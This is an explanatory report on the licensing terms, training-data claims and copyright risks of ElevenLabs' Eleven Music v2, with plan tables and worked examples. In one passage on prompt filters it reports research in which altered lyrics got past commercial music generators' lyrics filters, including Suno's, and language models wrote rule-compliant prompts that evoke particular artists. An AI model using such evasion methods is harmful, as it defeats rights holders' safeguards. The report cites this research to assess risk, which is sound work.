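Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. The law is meant to help consumers compare systems and decide how far to trust them, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The required disclosures include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether any of the data is under copyright and when the developer collected it. Developers also have to disclose whether they bought or licensed the datasets, which ElevenLabs' customers would want to know.

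The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024) appears to apply to v2. It covers systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, whether or not users pay. According to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, it also covers new versions that materially change how a system performs. The few exemptions concern security, aircraft and national defence.

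ElevenLabs may have posted the required document for its music models, but if so, it is not easy to find. In June 2026, the company's *AI Transparency* page mainly listed outside AI providers, such as Google and OpenAI, whose systems ElevenLabs uses in its products.

Customers might not learn much even from a proper disclosure. The law requires only a "high-level summary", and Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* shows how general one can be. It lists users' content and activity, "certain other licensed content", music descriptions written by language models and, for a separate feature, public instrument samples. A songwriter reading this cannot tell which catalogues Suno licensed or whether their own songs were included.

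California's law also does not forbid training on unlicensed music. The state chose to require disclosure rather than restrict the data itself, as Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* points out. A developer could therefore comply by disclosing that it had copied songs without permission. A disclosure from ElevenLabs would be useful because it would commit the company to a more specific claim than "licensed data", and others could then test that claim.

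### The EU's training summary

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of "general-purpose" models to publish a summary of their training content. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The requirement probably does not cover a model that only makes music.

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. One of the Commission's examples is a music model trained with ten times that much computation. It meets the rule of thumb because singing lyrics counts as generating language. But if it can only make music competently, the Commission does not regard it as general-purpose, and its developer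 does not have to publish the summary.

This description fits v2 well. Unlike the model in the example, v2 can also add sound effects to a track, but the Commission reaches the same conclusion about a model that generates only sound effects. ElevenLabs has not disclosed how much computation it used to train v2, but the amount would hardly matter under the Commission's interpretation.

The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means and that each model needs its own assessment. If a court applied the duty to music models, ElevenLabs would have no extra time to comply, because the August 2027 deadline covers only models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and Eleven Music launched three days later. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

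### Is the claim believable without disclosure?

ElevenLabs has strong reasons not to lie about its training data. It sells v2 to businesses that want to avoid copyright trouble, and it depends on music companies that could refuse to renew their licences. Owners of any songs it used without a licence could sue. In August 2025, while announcing a deal with ElevenLabs, Laurent Hubert of Kobalt described the company as "committed to sourcing data directly from rightsholders", according to Billboard. Because of the deal, his statement is not independent evidence, but Kobalt would be embarrassed if it proved false.

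ElevenLabs also had access to plenty of licensed music. SourceAudio's AI programme has 14 million songs, which come to 700,000 hours if each lasts three minutes. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* describes leaked files, apparently from 2023 and 2024, in which Suno listed datasets totalling at least 217,000 hours. ElevenLabs could have matched that total with less than a third of SourceAudio's songs. Production music may be a poorer source of pop vocals than famous records, but ElevenLabs did not need to copy songs without permission just to have enough music.

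The licences are weaker evidence than they seem. Merlin, Kobalt and Believe also licensed Udio, despite the lawsuits over its training data. Music companies evidently sign with AI developers that may have trained on unlicensed music, so their deals with ElevenLabs do not show that they checked what it had already used. Each licensor also knows only what it supplied.

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company from training on unlicensed music only if someone is likely to find out. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents US record labels, had already accused Suno of taking songs from YouTube. Files leaked in a hack confirmed this and revealed the scale, with more than 113,000 hours of audio in the YouTube Music dataset alone. No licence or disclosure law had made these details public. Customers have less leverage than rights holders because ElevenLabs disclaims any warranty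 of non-infringement in its general Terms.

If the training set contains unlicensed music, an honest mistake is a more likely cause than a lie. For example, an artist who sampled an old soul record without permission might tell LANDR that they own the track, and LANDR might license it to ElevenLabs in good faith. ElevenLabs would then have trained on an unlicensed recording without knowing it. If ElevenLabs licensed a million tracks and one in 10,000 had such a problem, the training set would contain 100 tracks that the licensor had no right to license. No company could realistically guarantee that every track is properly licensed, so "only licensed data" is best understood as a description of how ElevenLabs obtains its music.

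Publishing a list of works would help catch these mistakes, since songwriters and labels could search it for music that nobody had permission to license. A list could not expose deliberate copying, because a company that had copied songs secretly would leave them out. To detect that, someone would have to compare the list with the files ElevenLabs used for training. An independent auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement, without making the licensors' catalogues public.

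## What may a customer do with a track under each plan?

As of December 2026, a customer who subscribes to ElevenCreative online may use a generated track in almost any advertisement, video, podcast or shop. The main exceptions are film, television, radio and larger commercial games, which need a negotiated Enterprise contract. The rules were much stricter when Eleven Music launched, and ElevenLabs has rewritten them several times. The consumer app, ElevenMusic, has its own plans and rules.

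### How the documents fit together

The general Terms of Service cover every ElevenLabs product, though a large customer may have a signed agreement instead. The Music Terms add rules for music and end with Exhibit A, a table of what each plan allows. Complying with this table is a "material obligation" of the customer's main agreement, so a customer who puts a track on television without the right plan breaches that agreement. ElevenLabs can also issue extra terms for a single model, and from November 2025 the terms for v1 contained the plan table.

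The music rules are meant to prevail over the general ones if the two conflict. ElevenLabs wrote this into the Music Terms of 4 August 2025. It describes the current Music Terms only as a supplement, but courts tend to prefer a specific rule to a general one.

### From a list of bans to a ladder of plans

ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025), dated 5 August, allowed commercial use on every paid plan, with major exceptions. Self-serve customers could not use tracks in television programmes, films, "other visual media", television or radio advertisements, live broadcasts or commercial video games, or at high-traffic public events. Taken literally, "other visual media" included YouTube videos. Customers also could not make a track available to a company or other organisation, which seems to have ruled out most client work. Starter customers could not release tracks on streaming services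 such as Spotify.

Data Phoenix objected that these terms banned most commercial uses even though ElevenLabs advertised clearance for nearly all of them. This fairly described the rules at launch.

Nine days later, ElevenLabs (2025) limited the media ban to "offline" uses, meaning those outside the internet and mobile apps. This opened online advertising to every paid plan. ElevenLabs also removed commercial games from the list of bans and dropped the rule against Starter customers releasing tracks on Spotify. Enterprise customers still could not release tracks on streaming services. ElevenLabs also barred customers from licensing out libraries of more than 100 tracks. ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025) lowered that limit to 25 in a version dated 18 August.

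The next change applied to customers who enrolled on or after 21 November 2025. Earlier customers apparently kept the August rules, so two people on the same plan could have different rights. The new version of ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025), last updated on 25 November, tied each kind of use to a plan:

- **Free** customers had no commercial rights.
- **Starter and Creator** customers could use tracks in ordinary social media posts and to promote themselves, but not in podcasts, advertisements or client work. Creator customers could also release tracks on streaming services.
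- **Pro** customers could also use tracks in independent games and in podcasts and videos without sponsors.
- **Scale and Business** customers could also use tracks in online advertisements, branded web series, websites and apps. They still could not use them in film, on television, for corporate clients or in offline commerce.

This left small customers with fewer rights. A freelancer on Starter could use a track in an online advertisement under the August rules, but one who enrolled in December could not. Some limits were very specific. For example, a Scale customer could use a track in a podcast but not as its theme music.

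Every plan from Free to Business also required customers to credit ElevenLabs wherever they published a track. The credit had to resemble "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs" and be at least as prominent as the text around it. An advertisement using the track would have had to include this credit.

### Which rules applied to v2 at launch?

The exact plan rules for v2 on 26 May 2026 are unknown. The terms of 25 November 2025 covered only v1 and its updates, such as a v1.5, so they did not automatically extend to v2. ElevenLabs listed the terms for each model on a separate page, *Music Model-Specific Terms* (2025), which still had its November date and did not mention v2 five days after the launch. The nearest known versions are the November terms, which were still online on 8 April, and the Music Terms of 9 October 2026.

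ElevenLabs probably loosened the rules around the time of the launch. By 8 June, the product page's FAQ excluded only film, television and larger games. invideo's *ElevenLabs Music* (2026), published by a video-making service that offers v2 to its own users, quotes a similar rule from ElevenLabs' website in August. A customer who used v2 in an online advertisement that summer was therefore probably within the rules, even on a cheap plan. But the FAQ is not the contract, so customers from that period have reason to keep a copy of the terms they accepted.

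The October table excludes radio, but neither the June FAQ nor the wording quoted in August does. ElevenLabs may have added the exclusion in the autumn, or the earlier pages may have omitted an existing one. A bakery that relied on the website when it bought a local radio campaign in July could have breached the licence terms without knowing it.

### The rules since October 2026

The Music Terms of 9 October were still in force on 3 December. The table below gives their main rules, with the monthly prices that invideo listed in August. A "Studio Game" is a commercial game that is too successful, or whose company is too successful, to count as an "Indie Game". Model resale means offering ElevenLabs' music models to other people.

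| Plan | Who may buy it | Downloads per month | Streaming release | Film, TV, radio and Studio Games | Music libraries and model resale | Credit to ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Individuals | None | No | No | No | Required |
| Starter ($6) | Individuals | 30 minutes | No | No | No | Not required |
| Creator ($22) | Individuals | 250 minutes | Yes | No | No | Not required |
| Pro ($99) | Individuals | 500 minutes | Yes | No | No | Not required |
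| Scale ($299) | Individuals and organisations with fewer than 10 employees | 1,500 minutes | Yes | No | No | Not required |
| Business ($990) | Individuals and organisations with fewer than 50 employees | 4,000 minutes | Yes | No | No | Not required |
| Enterprise Music Lite | Anyone | Negotiated | Yes | No | Negotiated | Not required |
| Enterprise Music | Anyone | Negotiated | Yes | Yes | Negotiated | Not required |

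Every plan in the table permits all other commercial use, online and offline. This is a large expansion since November. An individual can now use a track from the $6 plan in online advertising, a use that previously required the Scale plan. Customers may also use tracks offline, for example as background music in a shop.

Organisations benefit less because they still cannot buy the four cheapest plans. If the bakery bought Starter, ElevenLabs could suspend its account, and the bakery could lose its tracks and the fees it had paid. A company with 50 or more employees has to negotiate an Enterprise contract even for a single online advertisement.

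An Enterprise contract does not guarantee television rights either. The October table lists two Enterprise plans, and one of them, Enterprise Music Lite, has the same media exclusions as Starter. In August, invideo had reported that Enterprise plans covered all commercial use.

Most self-serve customers can also generate less music than under the November rules. The monthly allowance fell from 30 minutes to 17 on Starter and from 250 to 62 on Creator, though it rose from 4,000 to 4,800 on Business. Seventeen minutes is enough for 34 attempts at a 30-second jingle, and discarded attempts count toward the allowance.

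**Free plan.** The rules for Free customers are inconsistent. The October table gives them the same commercial media rights as Starter customers, but the general terms of February 2026 limited them to non-commercial use. In a company post updated on 30 November, White also describes the commercial licence as something "that comes with paid plans". If the music rules prevail over the general terms, Free customers have commercial rights, but these are of little use because the plan doesn't allow downloads. For business use, a paid plan is the better choice.

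**Film, television and radio.** The Music Terms define a Studio Game in detail but don't define film, television or radio, so it is unclear whether a short film on YouTube counts as film, or an advertisement on a streaming service as television. Under the August 2025 rules, anything on the internet or a mobile app counted as online, but the current terms contain no such test. An advertiser who wants to use a track in one of these places should ask ElevenLabs for a written answer.

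**Music libraries.** A general ban on music libraries has replaced the old limits of 100 and 25 tracks for customers on self-serve plans. A library is now any collection of tracks that a customer makes available for other people to use in their own content, even for free. A YouTuber who posts a folder of generated tracks for other YouTubers to use would break this rule.

ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace Addendum* (2026) lets customers sell individual tracks through the company's Music Marketplace. According to ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace*, the seller's share of each sale starts at 25% of the price. Buyers choose a licence for their intended use, such as social media or paid marketing. No marketplace licence allows streaming release, so a Creator customer can put their own generated tracks on Spotify but not tracks bought from the marketplace.

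**Apps.** ElevenLabs invites developers to embed music generation in their products, but bans model resale on self-serve plans. A meditation app can generate a new track every morning and play it to its users, as long as the developer gives nobody else access to the model. An app that lets users type their own prompts may count as model resale and need ElevenLabs' written permission. The looser November rules treated a company as a reseller only if it added little to the model. Developers also have to check the separate music exhibit in ElevenLabs' *ElevenAPI Terms* (2026).

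ElevenLabs can change the Music Terms, including the table. A change that materially reduces customers' rights takes effect 30 days after notice, or immediately if the law or a safety risk requires it. Changes apply "prospectively", but it is unclear from the terms whether a new ban would stop a customer from using an old track in a new advertisement. A business planning a long campaign should save a dated copy of the terms and proof of its plan when it makes the track.

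### Four examples

The following cases compare the rules of 25 November 2025, for v1, with those of 9 October 2026, for all models.

| Case | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agency with eight employees, on Scale, makes an online advertisement for a client | Probably not allowed | Allowed |
| A bakery on Scale runs an advertisement on television | Not allowed | Not allowed; needs Enterprise Music |
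| A musician on Starter releases a song on Spotify | Not allowed | Not allowed; needs Creator or above |
| A developer on Pro sells an independent game, and its revenue passes $500,000 | Allowed, with no stated revenue limit | Allowed for 60 more days, then needs Enterprise Music |

In November, the Scale plan covered online advertising but excluded "corporate client use". ElevenLabs did not define this phrase, but an agency's work for a company is the most natural example. An agency on Scale could therefore use a generated track to advertise itself online, but probably not to advertise a client.

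The October table does not exclude client work. The limit on employees applies to whoever buys the plan, so an agency with eight employees can apparently use Scale to make an advertisement for a very large company. The agency should deliver the music as part of a finished advertisement, because a folder of ten tracks for the client to use in future videos fits the definition of a banned music library.

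The bakery can put its advertisement on Instagram and play the jingle in its shop, but it needs Enterprise Music to advertise on local television. Enterprise Music has no public price, so if the bakery may want to advertise on television later, it should ask for a quote before building a campaign around the jingle.

A musician on Starter who wants to release a track on Spotify can do so by upgrading to Creator, which also covers tracks already in the account. Going back to Starter afterwards is riskier. Under the November rules, ElevenLabs treated older tracks after an upgrade as if the customer had made them on the higher plan. Under the October terms, which omit that rule, each track is subject after a downgrade to the plan "in effect when that Output was created".

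Suppose the musician makes a song on Starter in March, upgrades in April to release it, and downgrades in May. On a literal reading of the October terms, the song would return to Starter rights in May, and the musician would lose the right to keep it on Spotify. ElevenLabs may not intend this result, but upgrading before generating the song is safer, because a track made on Creator keeps its Creator rights after a downgrade. The musician must also follow Spotify's rules on disclosing AI-generated music.

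In November, the Pro plan covered "indie games" without defining them, so a game didn't automatically lose coverage by earning more than $500,000. Under the October terms, an Indie Game must have earned less than $500,000 since its first commercial release, including downloadable extras. It must also come from a developer or publisher whose games together earned less than $1 million in its last financial year. Both amounts exclude refunds and online store fees but include income from advertising and other sources.

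For example, if the game costs $10 and the store keeps 30%, the developer earns $7 per copy. Without refunds or other income, the game stops being an Indie Game when it sells its 71,429th copy. Players will have paid about $714,000 by then. The terms make customers responsible for monitoring whether their own games still qualify.

The developer then has 60 days to obtain a plan that covers Studio Games or stop using the music in the game. If it stops, players who already have a copy can keep the music, but the developer has to replace it in copies distributed after the deadline. The developer is in a weak bargaining position because it needs a contract quickly and ElevenLabs knows the game is selling. A developer that hopes its game will sell well would be safer agreeing on a price in advance or keeping replacement music ready.

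The second limit can apply even before a game goes on sale. If a company's older games earned $1.2 million last year, its new game does not qualify as an Indie Game. A free game with no advertising or other income is allowed on any plan, because a game has to make money to count as a Studio Game.

### The ElevenMusic app

An ElevenCreative subscription gives a customer nothing in ElevenMusic, and vice versa. The two are easy to confuse because both have a plan called Pro. White gives the price of ElevenMusic Pro as $9.99 a month, about a tenth of the price of ElevenCreative Pro.

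ElevenLabs changed the app's rules when it introduced Music v2.5 on 11 September 2026. Mulliner announced that Free users could download five tracks a day and Pro users 400 a month, all in lossless quality. In ElevenCreative, by contrast, Free users can't download anything, and high-quality downloads start with the $99 plan.

App users have rights to their tracks from the moment they create them, and keep those rights if they cancel or downgrade. This promise covers music made in the app on any plan and is not limited to v2.5. It is clearer than the downgrade rule in the Music Terms.

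ElevenMusic blocks downloads of tracks that reference other artists' songs. Because the app encourages users to remix each other's work, some of what they make has to stay in the app. Users can take their other tracks elsewhere, and White mentions a feature that saves them directly to SoundCloud.

Under the small print in Mulliner's announcement, what users may do commercially depends on their subscription and the app's own terms. A Free user may therefore have rights to a song without being allowed to use it in an advertisement. A business is better off with ElevenCreative, where the table at least shows which media it can use.

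### Were there really "no restrictions"?

Every known version of the rules restricts television use, contrary to the launch post's claim of "no restrictions on how you deploy it." Even Enterprise Music, which covers all commercial media, does not automatically allow music libraries or model resale.

ElevenLabs may have meant "no restrictions" as a comparison with a traditional sync licence, whose price depends on how widely and how long an advertisement runs. The October table doesn't limit the countries, the length of a campaign or the size of the audience, so the bakery can run its advertisement worldwide for years in the permitted media without paying ElevenLabs another fee for that use. This is a real advantage, but "no restrictions" is still wrong. The company's more recent phrase, "nearly all commercial use cases", is much more accurate.

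Other music services also sell different rights on different plans. In 2025, Epidemic Sound, a subscription music library, offered individual creators a plan at $9.99 a month, billed yearly. Business use, client work and digital advertisements required the $16.99 plan, and television and film required an Enterprise contract. Mubert, another AI music generator, limits its $14 plan to non-commercial use, according to *Mubert AI Music*. Advertisements require its $39 plan, and client work, apps and games require its $89 plan. By comparison, ElevenLabs' $6 plan gives individuals unusually broad rights.

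The best argument for tiered rights is that a track is worth more to some customers than to others. If ElevenLabs sold every right at one price, hobbyists would have to pay more or television advertisers would pay very little. Tiers also let ElevenLabs discuss a high-profile use with the customer before a mistake becomes expensive. The film and television exclusions may also reassure licensors such as Kobalt, whose songwriters earn money from sync licences, although ElevenLabs has not given this as a reason.

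ElevenLabs' system relies on the medium, which is a poor measure of a track's value. A company with nine employees can show an online advertisement to ten million people on the Scale plan, while a bakery needs an Enterprise contract for a radio spot that 5,000 people hear. The limits for games reflect value better because they depend on what the game and its maker earn.

Tiered rights also bring back some of the work that v2 was supposed to remove. A customer no longer has to find a publisher and a label, but it must check its employee count, its plan and every medium it wants to use. invideo advises brands to get a written grant that names their medium before using AI music in a paid campaign, because "commercial use" alone doesn't define what they may do. Following that advice, the bakery would get a contract that names local radio before booking airtime.

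## Can a generated track still infringe copyright, and who pays if it does?

A generated track can infringe copyright, and a customer on a self-serve plan should expect to pay if it does. Even a written grant naming local radio would not stop an outside songwriter from suing the bakery. ElevenLabs' standard terms require the bakery to indemnify ElevenLabs, which means covering its legal costs and damages, and give the bakery no indemnity in return.

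Licensed training data does not rule out infringement, because permission to train on a song does not by itself include permission to publish its melody. A near-copy of a licensed song could therefore infringe even if v2 learned from nothing but licensed music. (Whether unlicensed training is itself lawful is a different question, which the record labels' lawsuits against Suno and Udio raised.)

### How US courts decide whether a song was copied

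In the United States, someone who sues for copyright infringement must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Copying rarely has witnesses, so courts accept indirect evidence. The owner can show that the defendant had access to the song, meaning a reasonable opportunity to hear it, and that the two works share features that suggest copying.

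The owner must also show that the works are substantially similar in the parts that copyright protects. Anyone can use common musical building blocks. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled for Ed Sheeran because the chord progression and rhythm that "Thinking Out Loud" shares with Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" were too ordinary to protect, even in combination.

Independent creation is a complete defence. If two people write the same tune without having heard each other's work, neither has infringed. But believing a tune to be original is not a defence. In 1976, a judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" when writing "My Sweet Lord", and held him liable.

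When a model writes the tune, it is less clear whose access matters. If the song was in the training set, its owner can argue that the model had access and that the baker published a copy, even if the baker had never heard the original. If the song was not in the training set and the baker asked only for cheerful accordion music, independent creation looks like a strong defence. The case is harder if the baker generates twenty jingles and picks one because it feels familiar, since the baker's memory of an old song then influenced the choice but not the composition.

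Licensed training data could help the bakery, because ElevenLabs might be able to show that v2 never processed the song. But only ElevenLabs has the full list of what it used, and its standard terms do not oblige it to help a customer prove anything. A melody can also enter the training set indirectly, for example if a composer of production music imitates a hit too closely and the library licenses the result to ElevenLabs without noticing.

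If the jingle does infringe, the bakery is liable for publishing it even if it had no idea. Its innocence can reduce the damages.

### Imitating a recording and imitating a song

Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, copyright in a recording does not cover imitations, however close. The Act has no such exception for compositions.

Suppose v2 generates a ballad with the slow build, drum sound and dramatic key change of Whitney Houston's "I Will Always Love You", but with a new melody and new words. The owner of Houston's recording has no copyright claim over it, and Dolly Parton's publisher probably has none either. But if v2 puts Parton's melody into an accordion waltz, the track may well infringe her composition, even though it sounds nothing like Houston's record.

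Section 114(b) is harder to apply when a model reproduces a recording almost exactly. The exception covers a recording that consists "entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds". A developer can argue that its model generates every sound afresh. A label can reply that the developer copied the recording to build the model, so the model's sounds are not independent. The developer's argument seems stronger for a loose imitation, and the label's for a near-duplicate. The exception does little for an advertiser using a near-duplicate anyway, because the track also copies the song.

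### When a model reproduces its training music

Researchers call it memorisation when a model reproduces part of its training data. Developers can measure this, but few do, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). That survey names one exception among major releases, the openly available song generator YuE.

*YuE* (2025) tested its model in the mode where copying was most likely, giving it a 30-second audio clip and a song's original lyrics. The researchers scored the similarity of each of 1,200 training examples to each of the 1,200 corresponding generated samples with ByteCover2, software that recognises a melody across whole songs, and examined the highest 1% of scores. For comparison, they scored one collection that includes known cover versions and another whose recordings share only a genre. YuE's scores were well below those of the cover versions and moderate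 even by the standard of the genre collection. The researchers concluded that the model recombines musical patterns and does not reproduce whole songs.

This is good evidence that YuE does not copy routinely, but weak evidence that it never copies. Comparing 1,200 examples with 1,200 samples gives 1,440,000 pairs, and the top 1% contains 14,400 of them. If YuE had reproduced 20 songs outright, those 20 pairs would make up about 0.14% of the top scores and would barely change the overall distribution, yet even one copied track could get an advertiser into trouble.

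Roh and colleagues later found such cases, showing in 2025 that giving YuE the exact lyrics of a song can make it replicate that song, as *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) recounts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned how common copying was across a large sample, not whether anyone could provoke it.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) also reports fairly reassuring results. It audited a model that generates stems, the separate instrument parts of a track, and records which recordings are behind each output. The model rarely reproduced a training stem that was missing from this record. But the researchers warned that their counts are lower bounds, since their search tools could have missed some copies, and that a model trained on another catalogue would need its own audit. Their model also takes only audio prompts and was never given lyrics, whereas v2 takes text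 prompts and generates vocals.

No published test of this kind seems to exist for v2. ElevenLabs also has not disclosed how the model works, so results from other systems are only a rough guide.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* reports that memorisation in one common type of audio model increases as the training set shrinks. All else being equal, a developer that uses a small licensed catalogue could therefore have a bigger memorisation problem than one that trains on all the music it can find, licensed or not. ElevenLabs may have licensed enough music to avoid this in the main model. The fine-tuned versions, such as "70s Cambodian Rock", are more of a concern because their additional training sets are small.

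Licensed training limits which songs v2 could memorise. If ElevenLabs' claim is true, v2 was not trained on recordings owned by Universal, Sony or Warner, so it should not have memorised any. Any song it did memorise would probably belong to a company that does business with ElevenLabs. That company might prefer to complain privately to ElevenLabs rather than sue a business that used the track, but no public document requires it to.

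Developers can also reduce memorisation after training. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a method that steers the model away from memorised material while it generates a sound, and that reduced copying in an open model. It is unknown whether ElevenLabs uses anything similar.

### Songs the model never learned from

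A generated melody can also resemble an unlicensed song by chance. Popular tunes mostly use few notes and familiar rhythms, so some coincidences are inevitable when many customers generate many tracks. Independent creation should protect the bakery if it can show that neither the model nor anyone who worked on the jingle took the melody from the song.

Proving this may cost more than the jingle was worth. The owner of a famous song is likely to assume that an AI model was trained on it, and the bakery has no direct evidence that it wasn't. A US court can order the loser of a copyright case to pay the winner's legal fees, but it does not have to. Many small businesses would pay a modest settlement or withdraw the advertisement even if they expected to win.

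### Lyrics and audio from the customer

Customers can introduce an infringement themselves through the lyrics they supply. Lyrics are part of the composition, so setting someone else's chorus, or a poem still under copyright, to entirely original music can infringe. If the baker pastes in a verse from an old greeting card, v2 may set it to music even though it has no way to identify the author.

An uploaded recording carries a similar risk. If v2 reproduced the melody of the friend's band's demo as well as its mood, the band could easily prove access, because the baker uploaded the demo. ElevenLabs' training-data licences would be irrelevant to this claim.

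### Imitated voices

Copyright does not protect a singer's voice, but imitating one can still lead to a lawsuit. In the 1980s, Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had a licence for the composition and made its own recording, so it infringed neither the copyright in the song nor the one in the original recording. Midler sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

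Under that ruling, a bakery that deliberately imitates a famous singer's voice faces much more legal risk than one whose jingle happens to resemble it. Other states have their own rules, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which has expressly protected a person's voice against simulation since July 2024.

ElevenLabs does not ban all imitation of recording artists, only imitation likely to mislead people or suggest an endorsement.

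### What the prompt rules and filters can prevent

The current Music Terms still ban naming artists, songwriters, songs, albums, publishers or record labels in prompts. They ban lyrics only if the customer uses a "substantial or distinctive portion" and a reasonable person would conclude that the prompt was meant to refer to a particular song.

These rules do not follow the boundaries of copyright. Read literally, they stop a baker named James Taylor from putting his own name in a jingle, and they ban the title "Amazing Grace", although anyone may use that hymn. They may also ban the name Mozart, which ElevenLabs uses for one of its fine-tuned versions. But the lyrics rule may not cover a copyrighted verse so obscure that nobody would recognise it as a reference to a song. Another clause covers that case by making customers promise that they hold all the rights needed for whatever they submit.

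The rules still help by removing the simplest way to request an imitation and discouraging customers from creating evidence against themselves. A customer who types a song's title into the prompt can hardly claim later never to have heard of it. Customers who did not request an imitation have good reason to save every prompt, because a request for "cheerful accordion music" supports a defence of independent creation.

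Research on other generators shows that prompt filters are easy to evade. Roh and colleagues got past the lyrics filters of commercial systems, including Suno's, with altered lyrics that still led the model to reproduce the original song. *Ghost in the Encoder* also describes work by Nagarajan and Dong, who used language models to write prompts that evoke particular artists while complying with a service's rules. Neither result covers ElevenLabs' filter, but both suggest that a model can reproduce a song or a style even when the prompt contains none of the forbidden words.

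The output filter that ElevenLabs promised Kobalt would address the problem more directly, but ElevenLabs has not published how well it works. Such a filter has to recognise a melody even when the key, tempo and instruments change. *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (2026) treats this task as much like finding cover versions of a song. Its benchmark for testing detection software contains 350,654 pairs of tracks, built using three music generators and further changes to the audio that disguise the copying.

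Even a good detector could not determine whether a track infringes copyright. MiRA is designed to find copying in AI-generated music using four kinds of similarity score, but according to *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026), nobody has yet confirmed that its scores match human judgements across different aspects of music. In a US copyright trial, the reaction of ordinary listeners often matters a great deal. A low score therefore gives some confidence, but the bakery could still lose in court.

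### Who pays under the standard terms

Suppose a songwriter hears the bakery's advertisement and recognises their melody. The songwriter can sue the bakery, which published the jingle, and may also try to sue ElevenLabs, whose model generated it. The general terms determine how the two companies split the cost.

ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), dated 12 February, apply to customers outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK. Under these terms, ElevenLabs provides its services "as is" and disclaims every warranty, including non-infringement. So if the songwriter sues the bakery, the bakery can't hold ElevenLabs to any promise that the jingle doesn't infringe copyright.

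If the songwriter sues ElevenLabs, the bakery may have to pay those costs too. Customers agree to cover ElevenLabs' losses and legal fees from any claim related to their use of the service, their content or their infringement of someone's rights. "Content" includes output as well as input, so this agreement can apply even when the customer has done nothing careless. ElevenLabs may take over the defence and decide whether to settle, at the customer's expense. The agreement also protects ElevenLabs' partners and licensors.

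The customer's promise has no upper limit, but ElevenLabs caps its liability to the customer at $100 or the amount the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim, whichever is greater. ElevenLabs also excludes lost profits and indirect losses, which could include the sales the bakery loses when it withdraws its campaign.

These rules were probably in force when v2 came out. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found that a version dated 31 March was still online in August. The current version, ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), dated 9 October, has the same indemnity, disclaimer and cap as the February version, but adds a sentence that makes customers responsible for reviewing output before they use or distribute it. The Music Terms of the same date go further and require a review "for clearance".

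The bakery could argue that it relied on the launch promise and was misled. ElevenLabs would answer that the contract disclaims express as well as implied warranties, and that "cleared" referred to the rights included in a plan. The contract gives ElevenLabs the stronger position, though consumer-protection law could help some customers.

Courts might also not enforce the customer's indemnity in full. It applies only as far as the law permits, and US courts tend to interpret a contract narrowly when one party tries to use it to pass on the cost of its own wrongdoing. If v2 reproduced a memorised song in response to an innocent prompt, the bakery could argue that ElevenLabs was at fault for how it built the model. ElevenLabs might also decide that pursuing a small bakery would be bad for business, but a business can't count on either outcome.

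Most disputes with ElevenLabs go to private arbitration unless they qualify for small claims court or the customer opts out within 30 days of first accepting the terms. Customers also give up the right to bring a class action. If v2 produced the same memorised melody for 50 advertisers, each would generally have to bring a separate claim against ElevenLabs.

### How the cap compares with US damages

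A copyright owner in the United States can ask for statutory damages, which do not require proof of financial loss. The normal range is $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect they were infringing. Owners generally qualify only if they registered the copyright before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Other owners can claim their actual losses and the infringer's profits from the infringement.

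The table below compares ElevenLabs' cap with the top of the normal range. The figures are for a customer who has paid the monthly price listed in August for a full year and bought nothing else from ElevenLabs.

| Plan | Paid in 12 months | Most that ElevenLabs would owe | Share of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $72 | $100 | 0.3% |
| Creator | $264 | $264 | 0.9% |
| Pro | $1,188 | $1,188 | 4% |
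| Scale | $3,588 | $3,588 | 12% |
| Business | $11,880 | $11,880 | 40% |

On Starter and Creator, the cap is below the normal minimum award of $750. The bakery, on Scale, could recover at most $3,588 from ElevenLabs towards a $30,000 award, with nothing extra for legal fees. To recover anything, it would first have to show that ElevenLabs owed it something, even though ElevenLabs has disclaimed responsibility for infringement.

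The cap can also shrink over time. If the bakery subscribes for two months, makes its jingle and cancels, it will have paid $598. If the songwriter finds the advertisement a year and a half later, the bakery will have paid nothing in the previous 12 months, and the cap will be $100. US law gives copyright owners three years to sue, and many courts start counting only when the owner discovers, or should have discovered, the infringement.

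The bakery can limit the damage by withdrawing the advertisement as soon as it receives a credible complaint. If it keeps running the advertisement, a court is more likely to find the infringement wilful. The bakery would also risk breaching the Music Terms, which forbid customers to use output that they know, or should reasonably know, infringes someone's rights. Business insurance may cover copyright claims over advertising, so the bakery should check its policy for AI exclusions before publishing the jingle.

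### Customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK

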